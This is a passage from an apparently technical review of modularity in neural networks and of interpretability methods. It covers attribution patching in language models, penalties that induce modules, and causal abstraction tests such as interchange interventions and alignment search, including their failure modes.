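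In three language models trained on next-token prediction, the maps similarly separated sentence structure from meaning. In Pythia 410M, for example, the structure subspace was far better than the meaning subspace at finding sentences with the same grammatical template, even though those sentences shared few words. The result for meaning is less surprising because paraphrases often share words.

With shuffled labels, the separation in Swin-Base disappeared. The method also failed, as it should, to separate an image's exact content from its category, since the content determines the category. According to the abstract, these properties "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the vision and language experiments used only neighbour retrieval. They show where the information is, not whether the models depend on it, and the motion experiment shows that the two can differ greatly.

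### Groups of neurons in large language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested causes directly in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, trained to predict the next token and then to follow instructions. Their 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain.

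To find the neurons that matter for a task, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for each neuron, and these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million of the neurons studied. The approximation works as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =".
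2. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation just before the answer.
3. Calculate how strongly a small change in each neuron would shift the model's preference from one answer to the other. This is the gradient, and a single backward calculation gives it for all neurons.
4. Multiply the difference between the neuron's two activations by its gradient.
5. Add up the results over all pairs, and keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals.

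For example, if a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the alternative, and its gradient is 0.4, its score for that pair is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts, or if a small change in its activation would not affect the answer. The method assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, so Han and colleagues checked the selected neurons by ablation.

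Across all pairs of tasks, the selected neurons had an average intersection over union of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Because the sets are equal in size, two tasks shared roughly 23% of their neurons within a domain and 6% across domains. Two random sets of this size would have an intersection over union of only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance. The groups also occupied many of the same middle and late layers, though language neurons appeared in early layers too.

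In the ablation test, the researchers measured how much one task depended on the neurons selected for another. While the model worked on the first task, they replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) |
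|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference in losses was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. Together, the results amount to double dissociations between language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning.

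The size of the losses depends on the type of ablation. Substituting activations from the alternative prompt removes information and also adds evidence for the wrong answer. In one of the models, setting the neurons to zero or to their average values caused losses of at most 8.5 points within a domain. These losses were still larger than those in other domains, but the model kept most of its ability without these neurons.

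The groups also become less distinct when they include more neurons. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Specialisation is therefore concentrated in a small number of neurons that strongly affect the answer, while many others contribute to several domains.

### Shared words and shared formats

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so they could activate the same neurons even if the model did no specialised reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of language pairs, but in less than 10% of pairs in each of the other domains. Its neurons separated language from the other domains but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

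The same prompts therefore do not produce the four groups in every model. But GPT-2 usually scored the same answer higher for both prompts in a reasoning pair. Attribution patching may detect little in a model that barely distinguishes the two prompts, so this baseline cannot rule out an effect of vocabulary in models that do distinguish them.

As a more direct control, the researchers grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts' words or sentences and measured how well the groups matched the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Groups based on shared neurons scored 0.78, while groups based on four measures of the prompts' wording or meaning scored between 0.04 and 0.39. Two tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, whichever measure the researchers used.

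These controls cover the prompts but not the answers. Most arithmetic tasks and some of the code tasks end in a number, and the method examines neurons just before the model writes its answer. Some of the overlap could therefore come from neurons that help produce numbers. Similarly, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template: two solved examples, then a new case.

### Weaker separation in related work

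Other studies of language models have found less consistent divisions. AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed the localiser, a brain-imaging method that selects units by how differently they respond to two kinds of input. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), removing the units they selected for language significantly impaired performance on linguistic tasks. Han and colleagues report that the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

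The selection method may explain part of this difference. A localiser selects units whose activity differs between conditions, while attribution patching selects only those whose difference also affects the answer. In the motion experiment, a direction could predict the evidence well and still have almost no effect on the network's decisions.

Hanna and colleagues asked whether models use different circuits for the forms of language, such as grammar and word meaning, and for tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. Han and colleagues report that Hanna's team found some separation, but object that the comparison puts many different abilities into a single category.

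### The size of the modules

A similar objection applies to the formal reasoning group of Han and colleagues, which combines nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven tasks on code and simple algorithms. They grouped these tasks because the same human brain network supports them. The clustering algorithm also had to produce exactly four groups, so it could not reveal a finer division. They report that tasks of the same type, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, use the same neurons, but they give no separate averages for logic. Smaller groups may exist within formal reasoning, but the reported averages do not identify them or show a separate part for each logical operator.

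The logic tasks were also poorly suited to finding such parts. In one of them, the premises are "U or W" and "not U", and the model must choose between "W" and "not W". The alternative prompt keeps the premises but changes the question from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?". A neuron that represented the conclusion W would have an attribution score of zero if its activation was the same under both questions, so the method would miss it even if it carried the result of the inference.

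Two other logic tasks make the same change, and the fourth replaces "some" with "all" in the proposed conclusion. Isolating a part for OR would require pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the premises use "or" or "and". One code task comes closer because it replaces ≥ with ≤, but these operators compare numbers instead of combining truth values.

The reversal motif in the recurrent networks is closer in scope to a formal operator than any of these domains are, because it performs one operation in several tasks. But it acts on directions, and the evidence for it does not show that a network would develop a similar part for negating statements.

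## What conditions make a modular solution more likely?

Softplus and tanh networks could learn the same tasks, but only softplus networks usually formed specialised clusters of neurons. Whether modules form therefore depends on the type of neuron as well as the task. Noise during training, penalties in the loss and the amount of data also matter.

### Mixing the parts and unmixing them later

Suppose a network must return the two unrelated numbers it receives, x₁ and x₂. In the modular solution, each number has its own hidden neuron. But as in the earlier example of two neurons shared by two tasks, the neurons could also carry a sum and a difference,

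h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2,

and the output layer could recover x₁ and x₂ by applying the same weights again. Both solutions give perfect answers. The modular one needs two of the four weights in the first layer to be exactly zero, whereas nearly any four values produce a mixture that the next layer can reverse. With four inputs and four hidden neurons, 12 of the 16 weights would have to be zero.

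Training starts from random weights, which already mix the inputs, and the loss puts little pressure on the network to remove the mixing. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) therefore treat mixed solutions as the default and ask what additional pressure would favour the rare modular ones.

### Changing goals and costly connections

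Biologists had already met this problem in simulated evolution, where a program repeatedly copies the most successful networks with random changes. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon changed the goal during evolution. Each new goal combined the same sub-problems differently, for example by joining two XORs with AND instead of OR. Networks became modular under these changing goals but not under a fixed one. A later paper, *Facilitated Variation*, reports that circuits of NAND gates also stayed non-modular under a fixed goal, even when that goal consisted of two XORs and an OR.

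Kashtan and Alon suggest that changing goals guide evolution to a region where good solutions for all the goals lie close together. Modular solutions are close together in this way because a network with separate XOR modules only has to change how it combines their results to meet a new goal. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later built a simpler model of the process that they could solve mathematically.

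*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) kept the goal fixed and tested the effect of penalising connection length. Each network received eight pixels as input and had to output whether the left half and the right half both contained a target pattern. Selection depended only on correct answers in one condition, and sometimes also favoured networks with shorter connections in the other. Each condition had 50 trials of 25,000 generations.

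| Result | Correct answers only | Connection cost added |
|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with one neuron that solves each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found perfect networks throughout the range, including many non-modular ones, so selecting for accuracy alone could not favour modularity. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular.

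The cost also raised Q, though less, when the task was to report whether any four pixels were on, which does not divide into halves. A high Q is therefore weak evidence that a network has divided its problem into meaningful parts. The neurons that solved each half perfectly are better evidence, because selection never directly rewarded correct intermediate answers.

### Noise that grows with activity

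Noise can also make modules more likely. *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (2023) reports that networks of on/off units evolved modular, error-correcting structures when they were subject to random errors. Qian and colleagues tested whether noise has a similar effect under gradient descent.

They trained a dense network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. During training, they added random noise to every hidden neuron, with variance

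σ²|h|^α,

where h is the neuron's activity and σ sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0, the noise is additive and has the same variance at all activity levels. With α = 1, the variance grows in proportion to activity, as in Poisson noise, which resembles the variability of some real neurons. With α = 2, the noise is multiplicative.

Spectral clustering found four clear modules, one per function, under Poisson and multiplicative noise, but none under additive noise or without noise. More noise made the network more modular but also increased its error.

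For a network with one hidden layer, the reason follows from a short calculation. Noise ηⱼ in hidden neuron j changes output i by Wᵢⱼηⱼ, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The noise in different neurons is independent, so the products of different noise terms average to zero. The expected increase in squared error is

ΔL = σ² Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α.

When α is 0, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, known as an L2 penalty. Rotating the hidden activity and reversing the rotation in the output layer leaves that sum unchanged, so additive noise penalizes the modular solution and a rotated mixture equally. When α is above 0, the penalty multiplies each squared weight by the activity of the neuron it comes from. Qian and colleagues call this a weighted-activity penalty.

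The two-number example shows why the type of neuron matters. Let x₁ and x₂ vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. A linear neuron can carry h₂ even when it is negative. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its summed input is negative, so the network has to add a constant, 1/√2, to h₂ and subtract its effect later. The average penalties, in units of σ², are:

| Noise | Modular solution | Mixed, linear neurons | Mixed, ReLU neurons |
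|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson | 1 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

With ReLU neurons, the constant keeps the mixed solution active even when there is little to represent, which is a disadvantage when noise grows with activity. Mixing carries no extra penalty if the neurons are linear.

The experiments followed the same pattern. A linear network that had to copy four numbers stayed mixed under multiplicative noise. The nonlinear networks used a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values to a tenth of their size instead of setting them to zero. Tanh and sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off for large inputs, produced weaker modules.

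Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and added the weighted-activity penalty, summed over all layers, to the loss, and the same four modules appeared. Penalising activity alone also produced modules, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. The weighted penalty avoids this because activity in a neuron with weak outgoing connections adds almost nothing to the loss.

Dropout acts like multiplicative noise, because switching off a neuron of activity h with probability p causes an error whose average square is ph². Dropout with p = 0.05 also produced modular connections. This may explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' image classifiers more clusterable, although image classification does not divide into independent functions as neatly as this task does.

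A similar contrast appears in evolution. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that under modular goals, mutations that multiply the strength of interactions lead to modular structures, while mutations that add to it do not.

### How much data modules need, and what they are good for

In Qian and colleagues' main task, the inputs were already separated. They also tested tasks in which two of the four numbers had to be mixed, either before or after the functions were applied. With the weighted-activity penalty, the network mixed those two numbers only in the first layer or only in the last, as the task required, and kept four separate modules in the other layers. The penalty can therefore help a network find parts that are not separate in its inputs, at least when they are mixed by a simple rotation.

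Modules also appear only with enough training data, and the number of examples required grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. To learn that y₁ does not depend on x₂, a network needs examples close enough together to show that y₁ stays the same when x₂ changes, and such examples become rarer with each added input. If ten examples are enough to cover one input, covering four at the same density takes about 10,000. A learner given the division in advance could treat the task as four separate problems and still need only about ten.

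With enough data, networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty handled noise better than those trained with an L2 penalty. In a mixed network, the contributions of irrelevant inputs must cancel exactly, and noise disturbs the cancellation.

Qian and colleagues also report much better generalisation, but in networks with built-in modules that processed x₁ and x₂ separately before combining them. The networks had to learn a bell-shaped function from examples in which both inputs had the same sign. Their error was almost as low when the signs differed, whereas fully connected networks did much worse there. In about two or three runs in 20, the modular networks still learned a different function that fitted the training examples but failed elsewhere. Like Li's experiment with the XOR chain, this experiment shows that the right division helps once a network has it, but does not test whether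 modules that a dense network acquires through the penalty bring the same benefit.

### Sparse weights in a network with five rules

A simpler way to encourage modularity is to penalise large weights. An L1 penalty adds up the weights' absolute values, so it pushes a small weight towards zero as hard as a large one and can remove it completely. An L2 penalty pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights in place.

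In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian compared the two using a dense network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The network received two seven-bit numbers, a and b, and had to output the last seven bits of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), each through its own output neurons. Every example included all five answers, so the network had labels for a + b, which is also an intermediate step in a(a + b). Learning a(a + b) is therefore not a pure case of learning from a final answer.

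To find the parts, the researchers set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they kept the most important quarter of the weights in every layer, leaving out any with negligible effect. Their modularity score, M, measures how far a weight's importance is concentrated on one rule. If p_r is the share of its importance that belongs to rule r, the weight scores

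(Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight that matters equally to all five rules scores 0, one that matters equally to two scores 0.375, and one that matters to a single rule scores 1. M is the average of these scores over the selected weights, with important weights counting for more.

Without a penalty, median M after training was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 for the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers. With an L1 penalty of strength 5, M in the third layer rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000. M reached intermediate values in the second layer, and the first layer stayed only weakly specialised. An L2 penalty of the same strength produced larger parts that preserved their rules less well and had lower M in the deeper layers.

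The strong specialisation near the output may partly result from the design of the task. Each rule has its own output neurons, so once a penalty leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected to only one rule's outputs, every weight leading into that neuron serves only that rule. This specialisation can arise without the network dividing the earlier computation into steps.

The researchers repeated the extraction on a family of logical rules that applied AND, OR, XOR or NOT to pairs of bits, or copied the first input. Each part again preserved its own rule better than the other rules. The scores for the other rules are hard to interpret because they count individual bits, and only 30% of the input bits were 1. Under AND, for example, always answering 0 would get 91% of the bits right.

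Shi and colleagues also tested whether the parts could work in new arrangements without retraining any weights. In one, they fed the output of the addition part, rounded to zeros and ones, into the multiplication part together with a, which gives a(a + b). In the other, they computed a² and ab separately and fed both into the addition part. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both arrangements were at least as accurate as the full network on a(a + b). Across all the networks tested, the full network's accuracy was as low as 78% of bits.

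The parts could therefore apply their operations to intermediate results as well as to the original inputs. But the researchers themselves did the routing, which Csordás and colleagues identified as the obstacle to reuse. Routing was easy here because the training targets put every result in the same binary code as the inputs. Recombination also worked without a penalty, though with much larger parts, so it does not require a strong penalty.

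### Penalties on long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position in space and made long connections more expensive. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, adds

λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

to the loss, where dᵢⱼ is the length of the connection and λ sets the strength of the penalty. From time to time, it also swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens the connections. A swap carries a neuron's weights with it, so the network's outputs stay the same.

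On one task, where two outputs depended on different pairs of inputs, the dense network split into two parallel modules, and its error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. In another comparison, an ordinary L1 penalty made the network sparse but not modular. This is consistent with the findings of Shi and colleagues, who measured whether individual weights served one rule, not whether the connections formed separate groups.

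Liu and colleagues also trained a network to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One hidden layer had a single active neuron, and its activity closely followed the sum under the square root. If all the information passes through this neuron, its activity must determine the answer, and therefore also the sum, which is the answer squared. The correlation would be high even if the neuron carried the answer itself, so it doesn't show that the network computes the sum as an intermediate step.

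Separate groups of connections may also depend on each other. When the researchers trained a network to add numbers modulo 59, it formed three visibly distinct modules. Removing any one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, because the network combined their results in a kind of vote. Béna and Goodman also found that structural separation did not guarantee separate functions.

*Growing Brains*, by Liu, Khona and colleagues, reports that ordinary training of recurrent networks on tasks with shared steps can produce neurons with similar functions, but these neurons are not especially strongly connected to one another. With the penalty, neurons with similar functions also end up close together and connected.

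Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a similar penalty to agents that moved through small grids. The agents were rewarded only for reaching their target, not for handling horizontal and vertical movement separately. Under a strong penalty, the network developed one module for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement. The researchers confirmed these roles by changing weights and watching the agent's behaviour. In a task with two keys, both modules still used the identity of the correct key, because movement in both directions depended on it.

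The agents reached their targets somewhat less often under the penalty. In the tasks with moving obstacles, the networks also relied increasingly on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. The penalty changed what the networks computed as well as how they arranged the computation, so the modules of a penalised network may be a poor guide to how an ordinary network solves the same task.

### Learned wiring

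Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, use training to position the neurons. In their method, learned wiring, each neuron has a position in three dimensions and connects only to neurons within a fixed radius in the neighbouring layers. Gradient descent moves two connected neurons closer together if strengthening their connection would reduce the loss, and farther apart if weakening it would. The connection disappears once the distance between them exceeds the radius.

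The researchers tested this on functions they had built from smaller two-input functions. They trained the networks only on inputs and final answers, and kept the true graph of intermediate steps for comparison. Averaged over a range of training-set sizes, networks that learned their wiring had 20% less error than a dense network on a tree of functions, 34% less on a graph that reused intermediate values, and 56% less on independent modules. The dense network did better when the target was a single function of many inputs. Networks with fixed, random sparse connections did worse than those with learned wiring on the targets with several steps, so sparsity alone does not explain the benefit.

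To compare the wiring with the true graph, the researchers grouped neurons by position, matched the groups to intermediate values and checked which groups were connected. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 only if the network has every true connection and no false ones. On average, F1 was more than three times as high as in untrained or randomised networks. For connections that start at an intermediate value, it was 0.47, and the networks missed true connections more often than they added false ones. A network that computes the function correctly may still score below 1, because different graphs can compute the same function.

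### Modules without an added pressure

A module that appears only under a penalty shows that gradient descent can reach a modular solution, but not that ordinary training does. The distinction is not sharp, because engineers routinely use both dropout and L2 penalties in ordinary training. Qian and colleagues calculate that dropout favours modules while L2 penalties do not. Two networks with the same design and data could therefore differ in modularity because of a setting their developers chose for other reasons.

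Ordinary dense networks may still compute some intermediate values. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the tree of functions, in networks trained only on final answers. A linear readout of the first hidden layer recovered the four lowest intermediate values with an average R² of about 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. They then used interchange interventions to test whether the network's answer depended on those values as the true function does. The average R² was about 0.36 in the dense networks, compared with 0.56 in networks with learned wiring and 0.59 in networks whose connections followed the true graph. Even the networks with the right connections scored well below 1, so missing modules do not fully explain the dense networks' low score. The gap between 0.36 and 0.59 still suggests that dense networks use these intermediate values less cleanly, even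 though the values are almost as easy to read from their activity.

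## What would show that part of a network implements a formal operator?

To show that part of a network implements an operator such as AND, researchers have to show that the network uses the operator's result, not only that a readout can recover it. In the dense networks that Zhou and colleagues trained, a readout recovered intermediate values well, but the networks' answers depended on those values much less cleanly.

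### Why reading a value is not enough

Consider an algorithm with one intermediate value:

z = x₁ AND x₂, y = z OR x₃.

Researchers often look for z by training a probe to read it from a network's activations. But z is 1 exactly when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5, so a linear probe can compute it from the raw inputs. A probe's success may show only that the layer still carries x₁ and x₂, because the probe could be computing the AND.

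A network may also compute a value without using it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the gender perfectly from this neuron, even though the neuron would never affect the model's output.

Probes can succeed even on networks that have learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a language model with random weights, and the probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon.

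### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It treats both as systems of variables, each computed from earlier ones. An alignment assigns a part of the network to each variable of the algorithm and translates that part's activations into the variable's values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input and every change to the aligned parts, two procedures give the same result:

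- change the network, then translate its new state into the algorithm's variables
- translate the change first, then make it in the algorithm

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use this idea as a common theory for activation patching, circuit analysis and several other methods.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a source input, then copy the activations of the part thought to carry z into a run on a base input. For example, with base input (1,1,0), z is 1 and the answer is 1. With source input (0,1,0), z is 0. Since x₃ is 0 in the base input, copying the activations should change the answer from 1 to 0 if they carry z.

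One success is weak evidence, because copying a part that carried only x₁, or one that carried the final answer y, would also change the output to 0. Other sources can distinguish these cases. With source (1,0,0), copying z should again give 0, but copying x₁ would leave the output at 1. With source (0,1,1), copying z should give 0, but copying y would give 1.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The eight inputs form 64 pairs of base and source, and one can calculate the IIA that different parts of the network would have.

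| What the part carries | IIA on all 64 pairs | IIA on the 12 pairs where the answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| z | 100% | 100% |
| x₁ | 87.5% | 50% |
| y | 62.5% | 75% |
| nothing that affects the output | 81% | 0% |

A part with no effect scores 81% because the algorithm's answer usually stays the same. An IIA therefore means little without the wrong parts' scores on the same pairs for comparison.

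### Distributed alignment search

The variable may lie in a subspace that no group of neurons matches. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes x₁ AND x₂. Its two hidden neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs 1 when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ carries x₁ and copies it from source (1,1) into base (0,1). The answer should become 1. But h₁ is now 0.60 and h₂ is still 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network outputs 0.

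The hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°. If the researcher rotates the activity back, the two coordinates equal x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate then turns (0,1) into (1,1), and after the researcher restores the rotation, h₁ + h₂ is 1.88 and the network outputs 1. The test on single neurons therefore rejected a correct hypothesis about x₁.

Distributed alignment search learns the rotation by gradient descent. It applies an orthogonal matrix R to the base and source activations, copies a chosen number of coordinates from source to base, and applies R⁻¹. The rest of the network then produces an answer, and the method adjusts R to bring that answer closer to the algorithm's while keeping the network's weights frozen.

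Geiger and colleagues applied this to a dense network with three layers. Its input was four objects, w, x, y and z, each represented by a random vector. It had to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z), which is true when both pairs match or neither does, and it was trained only on the final answer. It was always right, even on vectors not seen in training. The table gives the IIA of three algorithms for this task in a network with 16 neurons per layer, where guessing would score about 0.50.

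| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether w = x, and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| only whether w = x | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| the identity of w | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The best groups of neurons found by direct search scored only 0.60 for the two equalities in layer 1, so the rotation revealed structure that was not visible in individual neurons. The algorithm with only the first equality is more an incomplete version of the same explanation than a rival to it. The scores may be somewhat too high because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the examples used to fit the rotation.

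A subspace that seems to carry "w = x" could instead contain copies of the objects w and x, which later layers compare. To test this, Geiger and colleagues looked inside the subspace for a smaller one that carried w alone. They scored 0.51, no better than guessing, so the network seems to have stored the relation itself. In BERT, a language model, the same check showed that an apparent code for the relation between two words was made up of separate codes for each word.

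This is one of the clearest cases of a dense network computing a formal relation after training on final answers alone. However, two lines of work suggest that a network can have a high IIA without computing the relation, which would weaken this evidence.

### Many explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria select a single explanation of a small XOR network. In one approach, they cut the network down to circuits and interpreted the neurons as logic gates. In the other, they started from a logical formula for XOR and looked for places in the network that could carry the formula's intermediate values. Formulas built from AND, OR and negation can express XOR in 56 ways within the network's depth, and the researchers tested two of these.

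| Explanation | Number found | Criterion that each one meets |
|---|---|---|
| smaller circuit | 85 | gives every correct answer after removal of the rest of the network |
| logic-gate interpretation of a circuit | 45,543 | each neuron's gate value follows consistently from the values of the neurons that feed it |
| placement of one of the two formulas | 159 | IIA of 100% |

Both formulas had perfect placements, so IIA identified neither the algorithm nor its location.

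There are so many gate interpretations partly because researchers choose which of a neuron's activations count as "off" (0) and which count as "on" (1). Suppose a neuron's activation is x₁ + x₂, which can be 0, 1 or 2. If only 0 counts as "off", the neuron computes OR. If both 0 and 1 count as "off", it computes AND. Later neurons rule out some of these choices, but often not all.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

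Some of these explanations are compatible. A network can contain several circuits that each compute XOR, just as the networks of Csordás and colleagues seemed to contain several adders. The circuit criterion tests each circuit alone, so it shows that a circuit is sufficient but not that the intact network relies on it. The two formulas are a more serious problem because they passed a causal test in the intact network. If one of them contains an AND gate that the other lacks, perfect IIA does not show that the network has that gate.

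### Any algorithm can fit any network

A further problem concerns the alignment map, the function that translates between activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

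1. One could list all possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer results from at least some activations.
4. The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

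The algorithm z = x₁ AND x₂, y = z OR x₃ shows the idea of the proof. Every input produces different activations, so a map can translate the activations into a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input. If the first coordinate stands for z, we can look up the value of z from it, because it identifies the input, which determines z.

Copying the first coordinate from the code for (0,1,0) into the code for (1,1,0) produces a code that no real input has, because its first coordinate identifies one input and the rest identify another. The map can therefore translate it into any unused activations. The algorithm outputs 0 for this combination, so we choose activations from which the later layers output 0. Repeating this for every combination gives an IIA of 100%. The network only has to be able to output 0 and 1, because the map computes AND and OR.

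The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost certainly meet the second one when their weights are still random, although networks with ReLU neurons can fail it. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry about computation in general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts their argument that naive theories make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. The theorem shows that causal requirements don't solve this problem if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, although many people assumed they would.

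A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, using reversible neural networks. On the equality task, these maps reached nearly perfect IIA in all three layers of a trained network, whereas rotations had done much worse in the last layer. The flexible maps also exceeded 80% IIA in networks with random weights.

The results were more extreme for language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% IIA in untrained models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. Untrained models cannot do the task, so the alignment cannot reflect an algorithm they use. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes a network that gives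 correct answers.

### Do simple maps solve the problem?

One reply is to allow only simple maps, so that the map itself cannot contain the algorithm. Some evidence supports this. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task through next-token prediction, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start. Geiger and colleagues also found that rotations could not raise IIA above chance in small untrained networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

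Failing to find a variable with a linear map does not show that the variable is absent, because a network may store it in a way that no linear map can isolate. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix.

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose a language model's activity has two relevant directions. Direction d is −1 after "the man" and +1 after "the woman", and does not affect the next verb. Direction s is −0.5 in both cases, and the model writes a plural verb whenever s is positive. Treating d + s as the variable and leaving d − s unchanged amounts to a rotation by 45°.

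| | d | s | d + s | d − s | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | singular |
| Source, "the woman" | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | singular |
| Base after copying d + s | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | plural |

The map has linked a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output, so the intervention wrongly makes it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural. A rotation can transfer at most half of the difference in d, so it fails if changing the output requires a larger shift, but a map that can also stretch d has no such limit.

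Sutter and colleagues found such false features in real language models, using a rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on two-digit addition, where an earlier benchmark had proposed the carried 1 as a plausible intermediate variable. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, for example, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Plain rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to succeed.

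Three checks suggest that the match was spurious. Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. A similar map could also use the same carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do. These checks don't rule out a carry variable stored in some other form.

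Plain rotations did better in these experiments, but under stricter conditions they can provably produce false features too.

### Controls, new inputs and rival algorithms

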